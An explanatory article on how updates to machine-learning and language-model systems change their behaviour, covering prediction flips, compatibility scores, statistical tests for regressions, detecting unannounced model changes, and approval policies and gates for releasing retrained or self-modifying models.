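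In one simple example, accuracy of at least 90% earns the top grade, accuracy from 70% to just under 90% earns the middle grade, and lower accuracy earns zero. Retraining may therefore change all of a model's parameters and still leave it the same system.

The test gives some odd results. Two parcel-sorting machines with different models count as the same if they have equal profiles and grades, but Ferrario expects managers to resist this conclusion because the machines cost different amounts to maintain. In another example, a bug makes a fitness app worse, and engineers restore its original grade with a better model. The formula compares the app at launch and relaunch and, taken alone, would count it as the same system. Ferrario concludes that the original did not persist, since the criteria also rely on a continuous path between the two moments.

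Under the European Union's AI Act, an updated high-risk system counts as new if the provider had not planned the change in its original assessment and the change either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The high-risk category includes some medical uses. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies both this rule and its own test to a system that ranks emergency patients. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes its explanations. The provider insists that the system is the same because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment. By Ferrario's test the clinicians are probably right, because the additions altered the commitments the system has to meet, unless the provider had planned for them.

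For people who talk to an assistant every day, its identity may depend on whether it is recognisably the same conversational partner over time, and little on its commitments or accuracy. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) focuses on this continuity. An updated assistant could fail the test even if it did better at every task.

None of these answers settles whether an old measurement still holds. Under the simple grading scheme, a model whose accuracy falls from 96% to 91% is still the same system, although its error rate has more than doubled. If the hospital used its unchanged model to decide which patients to turn away, the new purpose could legally make it a new system, but the old results for sorting letters would still be correct. Anyone who reuses a test result therefore has to check what was measured, even when everyone agrees that the system is the same.

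### What users lose when they cannot see an update

Retraining can also invalidate measures of how staff use a system, because staff learn where the old model makes mistakes and check its work accordingly. A nurse who has worked with the letter sorter for a year may know that it handles cardiology letters well and that she should double-check letters about back pain. If the hospital retrains the model without telling her, she may keep checking the back-pain letters while the new version misplaces the cardiology ones. The earlier finding that nurses leave one in ten flagged errors uncorrected may then be out of date, even though the same nurses are working in the same way.

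Update opacity occurs when expert users cannot say why the current version of a system answers an input differently from the previous version (Ferrario and Hatherley, *Update Opacity*, 2026). Ferrario and Hatherley argue that users need not know every technical cause, but do need to understand enough to rely on the system sensibly. Users may lack that understanding because nobody recorded the relevant information, because it is too technical to help, or because it is in documents they cannot reach in time, such as release notes when a clinician is treating an emergency patient.

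Ferrario and Hatherley propose using thresholds to decide how to respond when an update changes the system. Users would soon ignore the messages if every update were announced, but their habits would go out of date if none were, and stopping updates would leave the model out of date. The provider decides in advance which measurements define correct functioning and divides their possible values into a few levels. A change that takes the system outside what the original assessment allowed triggers reassessment or a rollback. A smaller change triggers a notice to users if it is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. For example, if the letter sorter's overall accuracy stays at 94% but its accuracy on letters from one clinic falls from 95% to 88%, the sorter would remain at the same level, but the nurses who handle that clinic's letters ought to know.

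Ferrario and Hatherley prefer a few fixed levels to a continuous score, because small fluctuations in the score could cause repeated reassessments. Fixed levels do not remove this problem, since a system whose accuracy hovers around 90% could cross a 90% boundary every month. They accept that no general method can determine the right measurements and thresholds, so providers have to justify their choices case by case.

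Someone can give notice only if they know that the model has changed, and customers who use a supplier's model over a network may not know. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research on language models, warns that one model name can refer to different internal versions and that suppliers often mention minor updates only in a changelog. It recommends recording the exact snapshot, for instance by version identifier or access date.

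## Measuring what an update changed

Once an operator can tell two versions apart, it can measure what the update changed. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because it shows only the net effect. If the hospital's retrained letter sorter raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, it may have corrected 20 errors in every 1,000 letters and introduced none, or corrected 50 and introduced 30. The difference matters to nurses who base their checks on the old version's mistakes.

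### Running both versions on the same cases

To find out which happened, staff have to give both versions the same letters and mark all the answers against current medical guidance. If they used out-of-date guidance, they could count a correct answer from the new version as a mistake. Suppose they do this with 1,000 recent letters:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
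| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 letters that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. The 50 that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right are positive flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases, which is 3% here.

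The same table helps to show whether the gain could be luck. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 80 letters on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, about 40 of those letters should favour each. With b positive and c negative flips, the test statistic is:

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (50 − 30)² ÷ 80 = 5.0.

Equally accurate versions would produce a value this large about 2.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.025), so the improvement is probably real. If the hospital had tested each version on a separate batch of 1,000 letters and found the same accuracies, a standard test would give p ≈ 0.12, because one batch might have been easier than the other.

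Such a test has little power on a small benchmark. On the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study, an update that gained five tasks and lost none would have p = 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.06, by the exact version of the test. An update with no losses would need six gains to bring p below 0.05.

McNemar's test also does not measure how much changed. With 50 positive and 50 negative flips, the statistic is zero, although a tenth of the letters changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Staff should therefore also report the flip rate and read the flipped letters, because thirty new mistakes on routine letters may be tolerable, but ten on spinal emergencies would not be.

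### Compatibility scores

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) defines two related scores. Backward trust compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, here 870 ÷ 900, or 96.7%. Backward error compatibility is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, here 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. The other 37.5% are errors that staff have not met before.

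Error compatibility is useful when the new version is very accurate. Suppose it got only 10 letters wrong, 9 of which the old version had sorted correctly. Trust compatibility would be 99%, but error compatibility only 10%. A checker tuned to the old version's mistakes might then miss nearly all of the new version's.

Flip rates from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers divide by the number of cases the old version got right instead of by all cases. Dividing that way would turn the hospital's 3% into 3.3%. The difference is much larger when the old model is weak. In *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), replacing Meta's Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 24.5% to 33.1%. The flip rate was 8.5% of all problems, or more than a third of the problems the old model had solved.

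Accuracy also limits how many flips are possible, so Yan and colleagues adjust for it with a relative rate:

relative flip rate = flip rate ÷ (old accuracy × new error rate).

The denominator is the flip rate we would expect if the two versions' errors were unrelated. For the hospital it is 0.9 × 0.08, or 7.2%, so the relative rate is 3 ÷ 7.2, or about 42%.

### The early evidence

The first measurements came from image classifiers. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of a classifier that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but their predictions differed on 10.4% of the test images. If only the first copy was right on half of those images, and only the second on the other half, replacing one copy with the other would cause negative flips on 5.2% of images with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, with a far more accurate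 successor still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

Echterhoff and colleagues found the same in language models. They trained a small add-on, called an adapter, for each task on each generation of a model, then compared generations. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy by 0.2 points but flipped 10.3% of answers from right to wrong. Replacing Microsoft's Phi-1.5 with Phi-2 raised accuracy on the same test by 8 points and flipped 3.1%. In general, smaller gains came with more flips. On summaries, the flip rate exceeded 50% in one case, but there even a slight drop in a word-overlap score counted as a flip.

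An update can reduce resistance to attack in the same way. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied seven image classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. Even when the new classifier was more robust on average, an attacker could fool it on roughly 2% to 6% of images for which no attack had worked on the old one.

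### Recent measurements on language models

These results come from models that are now several generations old, but the problem persists in newer ones. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, tested successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama as judges of search results. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model. Each model graded from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a query, and the researchers counted a grade as correct if it matched a human's.

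Newer versions were not consistently better. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut the share of matching grades on one dataset from 55.8% to 35.6% when the prompt asked directly for a grade, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% when the prompt broke the judgement into a list of questions. With the list of questions, the share for Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 47.9% to 15.2% in one generation and rose to 56.4% in the next. An operator who had tested only one prompt or one of these updates could have concluded either that updating helps or that it hurts.

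Updates that improved overall accuracy also introduced new errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the human graders more often than version 3.1, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that 3.1 had graded correctly. Yu and colleagues traced such errors to changes in how the models judged, including stricter readings of the criteria and superficial keyword matching. These errors were more frequent with the more complex prompt.

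This also matters when one model grades other models' work, as GPT-4o did for the Princeton group. If the grader changes, a system's measured failure rate can change even though the system has not. The remedy is to have the new grader regrade a stored set of old answers before anyone compares its scores with earlier ones.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) examined five updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, each old model solved at most 125 problems, and the updated model failed 10 to 17 of those, a loss of at least 8%. The old model's confidence only partly explained which answers became wrong, and the link weakened on harder tasks.

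Both studies score single answers. Measuring flip rates for agents would need the same paired design, with each version starting from an identical copy of the database or computer. Testers should also compare the two versions' rule violations on each task, because a new version might issue the same correct refund but skip an identity check that the old version always made.

### Training the new version to keep what worked

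Developers can reduce flips by making the new version resemble the old one where the old one was right. There are several ways to do it.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Yan and colleagues' version, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty on a case = (α + β × [1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0]) × distance between the two models' outputs.

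With their preferred settings of α = 1 and β = 5, the penalty for departing from the old model is six times as large on a case it got right as on one it got wrong. Setting α to zero, so that the new model imitates only the old model's correct answers, worked much less well.

Weight interpolation mixes the parameters of the old and new models. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the old model on the enlarged data, then set each parameter to w × old value + (1 − w) × new value. A larger w reduces flips but eventually lowers accuracy. Developers choose w after training, so they can adjust it quickly if users complain. The mixed model takes no more compute to run than either original.

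Echterhoff and colleagues train a compatibility adapter on top of the new model. When the adapter predicts a word incorrectly, training pulls its prediction towards the old model's, and otherwise towards the new model's. Only the new model and the trained adapter are needed in deployment.

The table gives a better and a worse result for each method. "Ordinary" means an update without the method.

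| Method | Update | Flip rate, ordinary → treated | Accuracy, ordinary → treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Same image classifier trained twice | 6.4% → 2.4% | 69.7% → 69.5% |
| Focal distillation | Small image classifier to larger one | 4.9% → 2.9% | 74.2% → 73.5% |
| Weight interpolation | More data for a voice assistant | 3.3% → 1.4% | 83.4% → 83.4% |
| Weight interpolation | New topic for a news classifier | 3.5% → 3.6% | 87.9% → 87.6% |
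| Compatibility adapter | Llama 1 to Llama 2, language understanding | 10.3% → 6.1% | 72.9% → 79.5% |
| Compatibility adapter | Phi-1 to Phi-1.5, school mathematics | 2.0% → 2.0% | 30.0% → 27.0% |

The adapter's seven-point gain in accuracy is surprising, and Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combines knowledge from both models. It helped most when the two generations were about equally accurate. Phi-1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems, so it had little worth preserving, and imitating it reduced accuracy by three points. Interpolation's weakness is that it depends on the new model having started from the old one. When Schumann and colleagues interpolated between separately trained models, accuracy was low along most of the path between them.

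An update can also improve accuracy while making a model easier to attack. Angioni and colleagues applied focal distillation to ten updates of their attack-resistant classifiers. On average, ordinary accuracy rose by 4.6 points and flips fell by 1.6 points, but the share of images on which an attacker could fool the model rose by 15 points. In the worst case, it rose from 41% to 84%. When they included attacked images in the penalty, that share rose by only 0.3 points on average, and ordinary accuracy still rose by 1.6 points. A developer who reduces flips in one property should therefore retest the others.

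All of this requires access to the training process. A hospital that rents its model over a network can only ask the supplier to do it or keep using the old version for as long as the supplier offers it.

### Why some flips remain

Copying the old model exactly would prevent every negative flip, but also every improvement. Any change to the parameters risks losing some of the old correct answers, because the same parameters affect many cases.

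Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) showed in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that, within a single training run, a step that lowers the average error can raise the error on particular examples. They trained a small network on 1,000 images and constrained each step to avoid raising the error on any example. This removed many, but not all, of the prediction flips between one stage of training and the next.

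One reason an update can turn right answers wrong is that standard training scores only the probability a model gives to the right answer. Suppose a model gives "urgent" 40%, "routine" 39% and "unclear" 21%, and the right answer is "urgent". After a training step, the figures are 42%, 45% and 13%. The training score has improved, but the model's answer has changed from right to wrong. Adam and colleagues add that models may have to memorise ambiguous cases to get them right, and that this conflicts with learning general patterns.

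They therefore propose keeping both versions and choosing between them case by case, for example by using the new version's answer only when it is more confident than the old one. Any flip this causes would also have happened with the new version alone. They prove that the method also does not reduce accuracy if both versions are perfectly calibrated, which real models are not. The operator has to run two models for each case, and the old one may be out of date.

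Sheng and Lu tested which signals an operator could use to decide when to fall back on the old model. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, and comparisons of the two versions' probabilities helped most often on harder mathematics and code. No signal was best for every update, and most require access to the model's internals.

How cautious to be depends on how much worse a new mistake is than an old one. Träuble, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates*, propose changing a stored answer only if

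probability that the new answer is right ÷ probability that the old answer is right > cost of a negative flip ÷ benefit of a positive flip.

If the hospital thinks a new mistake does five times as much harm as a correction does good, it should change an answer only when the new answer is more than five times as likely to be right as the old one. It should keep the old answer when the probabilities are 70% for the new answer and 20% for the old, a ratio of 3.5. It should change the answer when they are 80% and 10%, a ratio of 8.

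### Systems whose answers vary

The comparisons so far assume that each version always gives the same answer to the same case. Many language models don't, so a single run of each version cannot show a flip, because the old version might also have failed on a second attempt.

Suppose the sorter always gets 800 of the 1,000 letters right and gets each of the other 200 right half the time, for an accuracy of 90%. If staff run the same version twice, about 50 letters will be right on the first run and wrong on the second, an apparent flip rate of 5% without any update. The 30 flips in the earlier example would be unremarkable for such a system.

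A simple precaution is to run the old version twice and use the flip rate between the two runs as a baseline. If the baseline is 5% and the flip rate between the old and new versions is 8%, the update has probably done some damage. A rate at or below the baseline is weaker evidence that the update did no harm, because an update that makes results more consistent in some cases can hide the harm it does in others.

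Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but Yu and colleagues point out that commercial services may still vary because of how they route and process requests. When they ran the Gemini Flash models three times on one dataset, the share of correct grades varied by less than 0.1 points. This is reassuring about the totals, but individual answers can change even when the totals stay steady.

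Staff need to run both versions repeatedly on the same letter before they can say that the new one handles it worse. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would divide the failures at least this unevenly. If the old version succeeded in all five of its runs, the new one has to fail at least four of five for p to fall below 0.05. If each version has ten runs and the old one succeeds in all of them, the new one has to fail at least five.

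Testing 1,000 letters this way could produce up to 50 false alarms. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.00005. With ten runs of each version per letter, or 20,000 runs in total, only a letter that went from ten successes to none would meet that threshold.

The repeated runs are more useful for two other purposes. Staff can calculate each letter's change in success rate and test whether the average change differs from zero. The sample for this test is the 1,000 letters, because treating the runs as 10,000 separate pairs would exaggerate the evidence. Staff can also read the letters that worsened most. Sheng and Lu cite a 2026 study by Cacioli that adapts the Reliable Change Index, which judges a change against the size of the measurement error, to repeated runs of language models. Cacioli argues that this method is more reliable than a flip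 rate from single runs.

The hospital has to record more than one answer per case from the old version while it is still available. If the supplier withdraws it first, nobody can work out the baseline.

### Detecting a change the supplier has not announced

Yu and colleagues cite Pozzobon and colleagues' study of a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. Updates to the service changed earlier results and even the ranking of the models that researchers had used it to compare.

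A customer can watch for such changes with a fixed set of test requests:

1. *Choose the requests.* Borderline cases are the most sensitive. A letter that the model marks urgent half the time may shift noticeably after a small change in parameters, while an obvious emergency will get the same answer from almost any version.
2. *Record a reference.* Staff send each request many times on one day and store every answer, along with the settings.
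3. *Repeat on a schedule.* They send the same requests with the same settings, for example every night.
4. *Test for a difference.* They compare the new answers with the stored ones.

For yes-or-no answers, the last step can be a comparison of proportions. If the model marked a borderline letter urgent in 250 of 500 reference runs and 300 of 500 later runs, the p-value is about 0.0015. For free text, staff can use a permutation test. They choose a measure of how different two sets of answers are, such as the average difference in length, and calculate it for the old and new sets. Then they pool all the answers, split them at random into two sets and recalculate the measure, repeating this several thousand times. If very few random splits differ as much as the real one, the model's behaviour has probably changed.

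A nightly test needs a strict threshold. At p < 0.05, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. At p < 0.001, it would raise about one every three years, but it would miss smaller changes.

Some changes affect too few requests for a small test to detect reliably. The first of Anthropic's serving bugs in August 2025 initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, so it would have affected about four of 500 test requests. At its peak of 16%, it would have affected about 80.

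The customer also cannot tell from an alarm what caused the change. Retraining, a new system prompt and a server fault can all change the answers, and the new answers may be better. An alarm is a reason to ask the supplier what happened, and to run the paired comparison on cases with known answers before relying on the old test results again.

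## Deciding whether to release an update

After comparing its retrained letter sorter with the old one in a paired test, the hospital has to decide whether to release the new version. With monthly retraining, it makes this decision twelve times a year. A rule that is sound for one decision can go wrong over a series, because small permitted losses add up and bad versions get many chances to pass by luck.

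### What counts as "no worse"

Few updates improve every measure. A retrained model that sorts a hospital's letters might find more of the urgent ones (higher sensitivity) but leave fewer of the routine ones in the routine queue (lower specificity). A hospital that insisted on gains in both would reject many useful updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, therefore call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. A measure counts as "no worse" if any loss is within a fixed limit, called the non-inferiority margin, a term from drug trials.

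To test an update on one measure, staff subtract the old version's score from the new one's and calculate a lower confidence bound on the difference. The new version counts as no worse if the bound is above minus the margin. In the earlier example of 1,000 letters, the new version corrected 50 errors and introduced 30, a gain of 2 points with a standard error of about 0.9. The lower 95% bound is 2 − 1.645 × 0.9, or about 0.5 points, so the update passes even with a margin of zero.

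A version that is exactly as good as the old one would rarely pass without a margin. If the two versions disagree on a share d of the letters, an equally good version has an 80% chance of passing when the number of letters is about

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d ÷ margin².

With disagreement on 8% of urgent letters and a margin of 5 points, n is about 200 urgent letters, less than a month's supply. With a margin of 1 point, n is about 4,950, which would take the hospital 20 months to collect. An operator who updates often therefore has a strong reason to choose a wide margin.

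### How approved losses add up

Suppose the hospital sets the margin at 5 points and compares each version with the one before it. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25, and later updates keep alternating. Every update is acceptable because its loss is within the margin and it improves one measure. Yet each pair of updates lowers both measures by 1.25 points, so 20 updates lower both by 12.5. If sensitivity started at 90%, it is now 77.5%, and the sorter misses more than twice as many urgent letters as it did at the start.

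Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when each new drug only has to be no worse than the last. Feng and colleagues expect it to be a greater danger with software, which manufacturers can change quickly and cheaply. It can happen without bad faith, for example if a manufacturer cuts costs by using fewer inputs or tunes its model too closely to its own training data. But some manufacturers of other medical products have released changes for commercial reasons, such as making it harder for competitors to compare their products.

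The risk that an unacceptable update passes by luck also grows with the number tested. If the hospital tests 20 unacceptable updates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

### Comparing with the first version, the latest or all of them

Feng and colleagues studied rules that a manufacturer could follow without asking the regulator, the US Food and Drug Administration, to review each update. At regular intervals the manufacturer proposes a version, which then has a limited time to pass before it lapses. Tests use only cases that arrive after the proposal. The four main policies differ in which older versions an update has to match:

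- *Baseline* compares each update with the first approved version, at a 5% error level. A manufacturer might defend this by arguing that the law only requires a product to beat having no product.
- *Reset* compares each update with the latest approved version, also at 5%. This encourages improvement but permits bio-creep.
- *BAC* (bad approval count) compares each update with every approved version. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any of its predecessors, and the policy limits the expected number of bad approvals.
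- *BABR* (bad approval and benchmark ratios) makes the same comparisons but allows more risk to a manufacturer whose product is getting better.

Under BAC, staff compare the update with the oldest approved version first and stop as soon as it fails a comparison. Each comparison can use the update's whole error allowance, because a bad update is approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail. In the simulations, all the updates in a window of 15 time points shared an allowance of 0.2 expected bad approvals. An even split gives each update about 0.013, compared with 0.05 under Reset. When an update leaves the window, its share becomes available again. Without a window, used shares would never become available again, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing.

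BABR adds a benchmark, which is an approved version that has beaten the previous benchmark with no margin for loss. It limits the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the number of new benchmarks. With a limit of 0.2, one new benchmark in the window raises the allowed number of expected bad approvals from 0.2 to 0.4. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two similar versions.

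They simulated each scenario 50 times with a margin of 5 points. In the "decline" scenario, updates followed the alternating pattern above for 200 time points. In "rise and fall", proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then switched between getting worse and getting better every ten time points. In "large gains", each proposed version was 4 points better than the current one on both measures, for 20 time points. The table gives specificity, and sensitivity was within half a point of it in every case.

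| Policy | Decline: final | Rise and fall: final | Large gains: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the decline scenario, Reset approved only about nine of nearly 200 updates, but they were enough to lower specificity by 7 points. Baseline prevented that loss but did badly in the rise and fall scenario, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still match the first version. BAC and BABR avoided both problems. In the third scenario, they averaged between 1 and 2 points less than Reset because their caution led them to approve good versions later. The paper's text also puts BABR 4 points behind Reset at the end of that scenario,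 but its results table lists both at 80.2%.

The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume a stable population. Feng and colleagues found that BAC still controlled errors when the population changed, as long as an update that was worse than the current version stayed worse. When the ranking of versions kept changing, BAC ended at 63.2% specificity, compared with 77.2% for never updating, because BAC approved bad versions that looked good for a while. The researchers advise checking that the ranking is stable before using either policy. They also suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule used only for the updates in between.

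### When the population changes

Never updating also has risks, because a fixed model can get worse as its inputs change. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a procedure that learns which approval policy suits the circumstances. The system can abstain, for instance by passing a letter to a nurse, and each abstention counts as a fixed loss. The procedure runs several strategies in parallel, from abstaining on every case to accepting each new version immediately. After each batch of cases, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × its average loss on the batch), so strategies with high losses gradually lose influence. The constant λ, about 1.6 in Feng's simulations, sets how quickly this happens. At that value, a strategy whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's on a single batch loses about 27% of its weight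 relative to the other.

Feng proves that the average loss stays below the cost of abstaining plus a margin, if the population changes by no more than a stated amount at each step. The guarantee is loose, because the margin in the simulations was 0.6 times the cost of abstaining. The hospital's system could therefore meet it with an average loss 60% higher than that of having nurses read every letter. The measured results are better evidence of the procedure's value. In four simulated settings, two stable and two changing, a version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed policies. Repeated tests against a baseline did well in the stable settings and badly when the population shifted after each approval.

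Feng also tried the procedure on records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2009 to 2019. A simulated developer retrained a model every quarter to predict deaths in hospital. Without updates, the first model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The learning procedure kept the average loss at about 0.08, while releasing every retrained model without testing lowered it to 0.075. Feng considers releasing untested models too risky, but the result shows that testing updates before release can slightly increase loss when most updates are good. The records' dates had been shifted at random to protect patients, which probably made the changes over time look milder than they were.

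On a decade of Yelp reviews, a model predicted star ratings from the text. Without updates, its loss rose from 0.85 to 1.15. Repeated tests were the best policy, and the learning procedure did almost as well.

The procedure needs the right answer for every monitored case, so the hospital would have to pay someone to check a sample of letters every month. It also tracks a single measure.

### One test set for many decisions

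Feng's policies use new cases for every decision. Because cases with known answers are expensive, developers often reuse a stored test set instead, which makes their progress look greater than it is.

Suppose the hospital's developers have 1,000 stored letters and 20 candidate versions, none of them better than the current one. Each candidate disagrees with the current version on 100 letters and is right on about half of them. The difference between their scores is luck, with a standard deviation of 10 letters, or 1 percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than the current version. If the developers release it and choose the next version using the same letters, luck may raise the score further. None of this gain will appear on new letters.

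Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested the simple rule of accepting any update that scores higher on validation data, the data that developers use to choose between versions. The test covered five collections of prediction tasks, including 12 clinical tasks. Sunaryono then scored the accepted updates on separate data and found that between 12.5% and 25.6% were no better than the model they replaced. That share was between 38% and 64% among updates with a validation gain of half a point or less, and at most 4% among those with a gain above 2 points.

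Sunaryono's remedy, the BRIDGE gate, uses different data to choose an update and to judge it. It splits 1,800 labelled cases into three parts, picks the best candidate on two parts and judges it on the third, repeating this so that each part is used once for judging. It then resamples the results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain might vary by chance. An update passes only if the lower 5% point of the gain exceeds a fixed margin. This cut the share of false improvements to between 0% and 1.7%. The average gain per released update also rose to between 1.8 and 3.1 times that of the simple rule. Any gate that rejects small gains will raise that average, so the increase does not show how many good updates the gate rejected.

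One weakness of BRIDGE is that it chooses a model again before release, using all 1,800 cases, so the released model may not be one that it judged. The study's bound on false improvements also assumes a population of tasks with one decision each, so it does not cover a hospital that reuses the same letters every month.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that do well on a fixed benchmark. Because such an agent adapts its next proposals to the scores it has seen, later candidates are no longer independent of the test cases, and standard corrections for multiple tests do not cover this dependence. The researchers' gate, REUSE, reports only the winning candidate or no change, so the developer never sees a score.

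Because of this restriction, the developer can learn about the test cases only from the list of past decisions, and statisticians can count the possible lists. With eight candidates per round, two releases in the first nine rounds could have happened in 36 × 8², or 2,304, ways. REUSE divides its error allowance among all the comparisons that any possible list could lead to. For an overall error rate of 5%, a candidate's share is 0.0016 in the first round and about two in a billion in the tenth round after two releases. The gate uses part of this share to test whether the candidate is better, and the rest to set a lower bound on the size of the gain. This gives at least a 95% chance that every release over the whole run is a real improvement.

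The drawback is that a later improvement must be larger to pass. If the benchmark has 10,000 cases and two versions disagree on 5% of them, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect, by Sun and colleagues' formula, is 0.85 points in the first round and 1.4 points in the tenth. With 2,000 cases, it is 1.9 points in the first round and 3.2 in the tenth.

The experiment used a small language model to propose changes to a program that classifies land by forest type. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals, and the researchers repeated the run 30 times with a benchmark of 2,000 cases. They used a separate set of 50,000 cases to check whether each release was a real improvement.

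| Gate | Releases per run | False releases in 30 runs | Real gain by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the benchmark | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points |
| Separate 5% test for each candidate | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points |
| 5% split equally over all 1,600 possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points |

REUSE made no false releases and lost almost nothing in final accuracy. The gate that released the best-scoring version each time made 75 false releases but reached a final accuracy just as high, so its mistakes were evidently too small or too brief to affect the final result. In a service in continuous use, each bad version would still affect whoever was using it at the time. The evidence also comes from one classification task, and Sun and colleagues cite studies in which reusing benchmarks did less damage than theory allows.

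### Rationing the risk of a bad release

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving mathematically that the change was useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for learning systems. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and ration the risk of error over the system's whole life. An update goes through four steps:

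1. The developer proposes candidates and screens them on development data.
2. The developer picks one and freezes it, along with the scoring rule.
3. The system reserves a share of the lifetime error allowance before anyone sees a test result.
4. The system compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn cases, and adopts it only if the evidence meets the reserved level. A failed attempt uses up its share.

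The kth attempt's share of the lifetime allowance δ can be δ ÷ (k(k + 1)). If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many attempts are made, so the chance of ever adopting an update that is not an improvement is at most 5%. The system may still find no improvements.

Wu and colleagues tried this on an image classifier. Over 25,000 draws, the first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the old version got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the old version got right, so the system adopted it. The developer trained a second candidate from the first, and it scored 0.43 points higher on development data. In the test, it was right on 401 images that the first candidate got wrong, and wrong on 405 that the first got right, so the system kept the first candidate. In a final check on 12,804 other images, the second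 candidate scored 0.04 points higher than the first. The test images came from a fixed pool, so the guarantee covers accuracy only on that pool.

Some of the group's earlier results did not meet the standard, and Wu and colleagues no longer count them as certified improvements. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a change to training had raised accuracy by 2.35 points on average over 25 paired training runs. The lower bound on the gain was negative. One of the bounds they use shows why. For scores between −1 and 1 it is

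lower bound = average gain − √(2 × ln(1/α) ÷ n),

where α is the error level and n the number of pairs. With α at 5% and 25 pairs, the second term is 0.49, so the bound is 49 points below the average. An average gain of 2.35 points would need about 10,850 paired training runs to bring this bound above zero. Other bounds are tighter, but the one the group also applied to these runs was negative too.

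The bounds also stayed below zero with up to 19 pairs on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft-landing task. In an earlier image-classification run, the system had adopted a change at round 21, but when Wu and colleagues recalculated the lower bound under several assumptions, it was negative every time. They add that the change may still have been a real improvement, since failing to certify a change is not evidence that it did harm.

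These cases concern claims about a training procedure, so each observation is a whole training run. To certify one frozen version, the group could instead draw 25,000 test cases and score them in about half a minute.

### Gating the error rate itself

A gate that checks for improvement protects only the measure it checks. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, by Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), who also worked on REUSE, studies agents that analyse data and announce findings, such as whether a generic drug reaches the bloodstream as the original does. Statisticians usually require such an analysis to announce a false finding at most 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. In an earlier agent with a 10% target, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 raised this false-positive rate from 8.2% to 78.0% on one benchmark.

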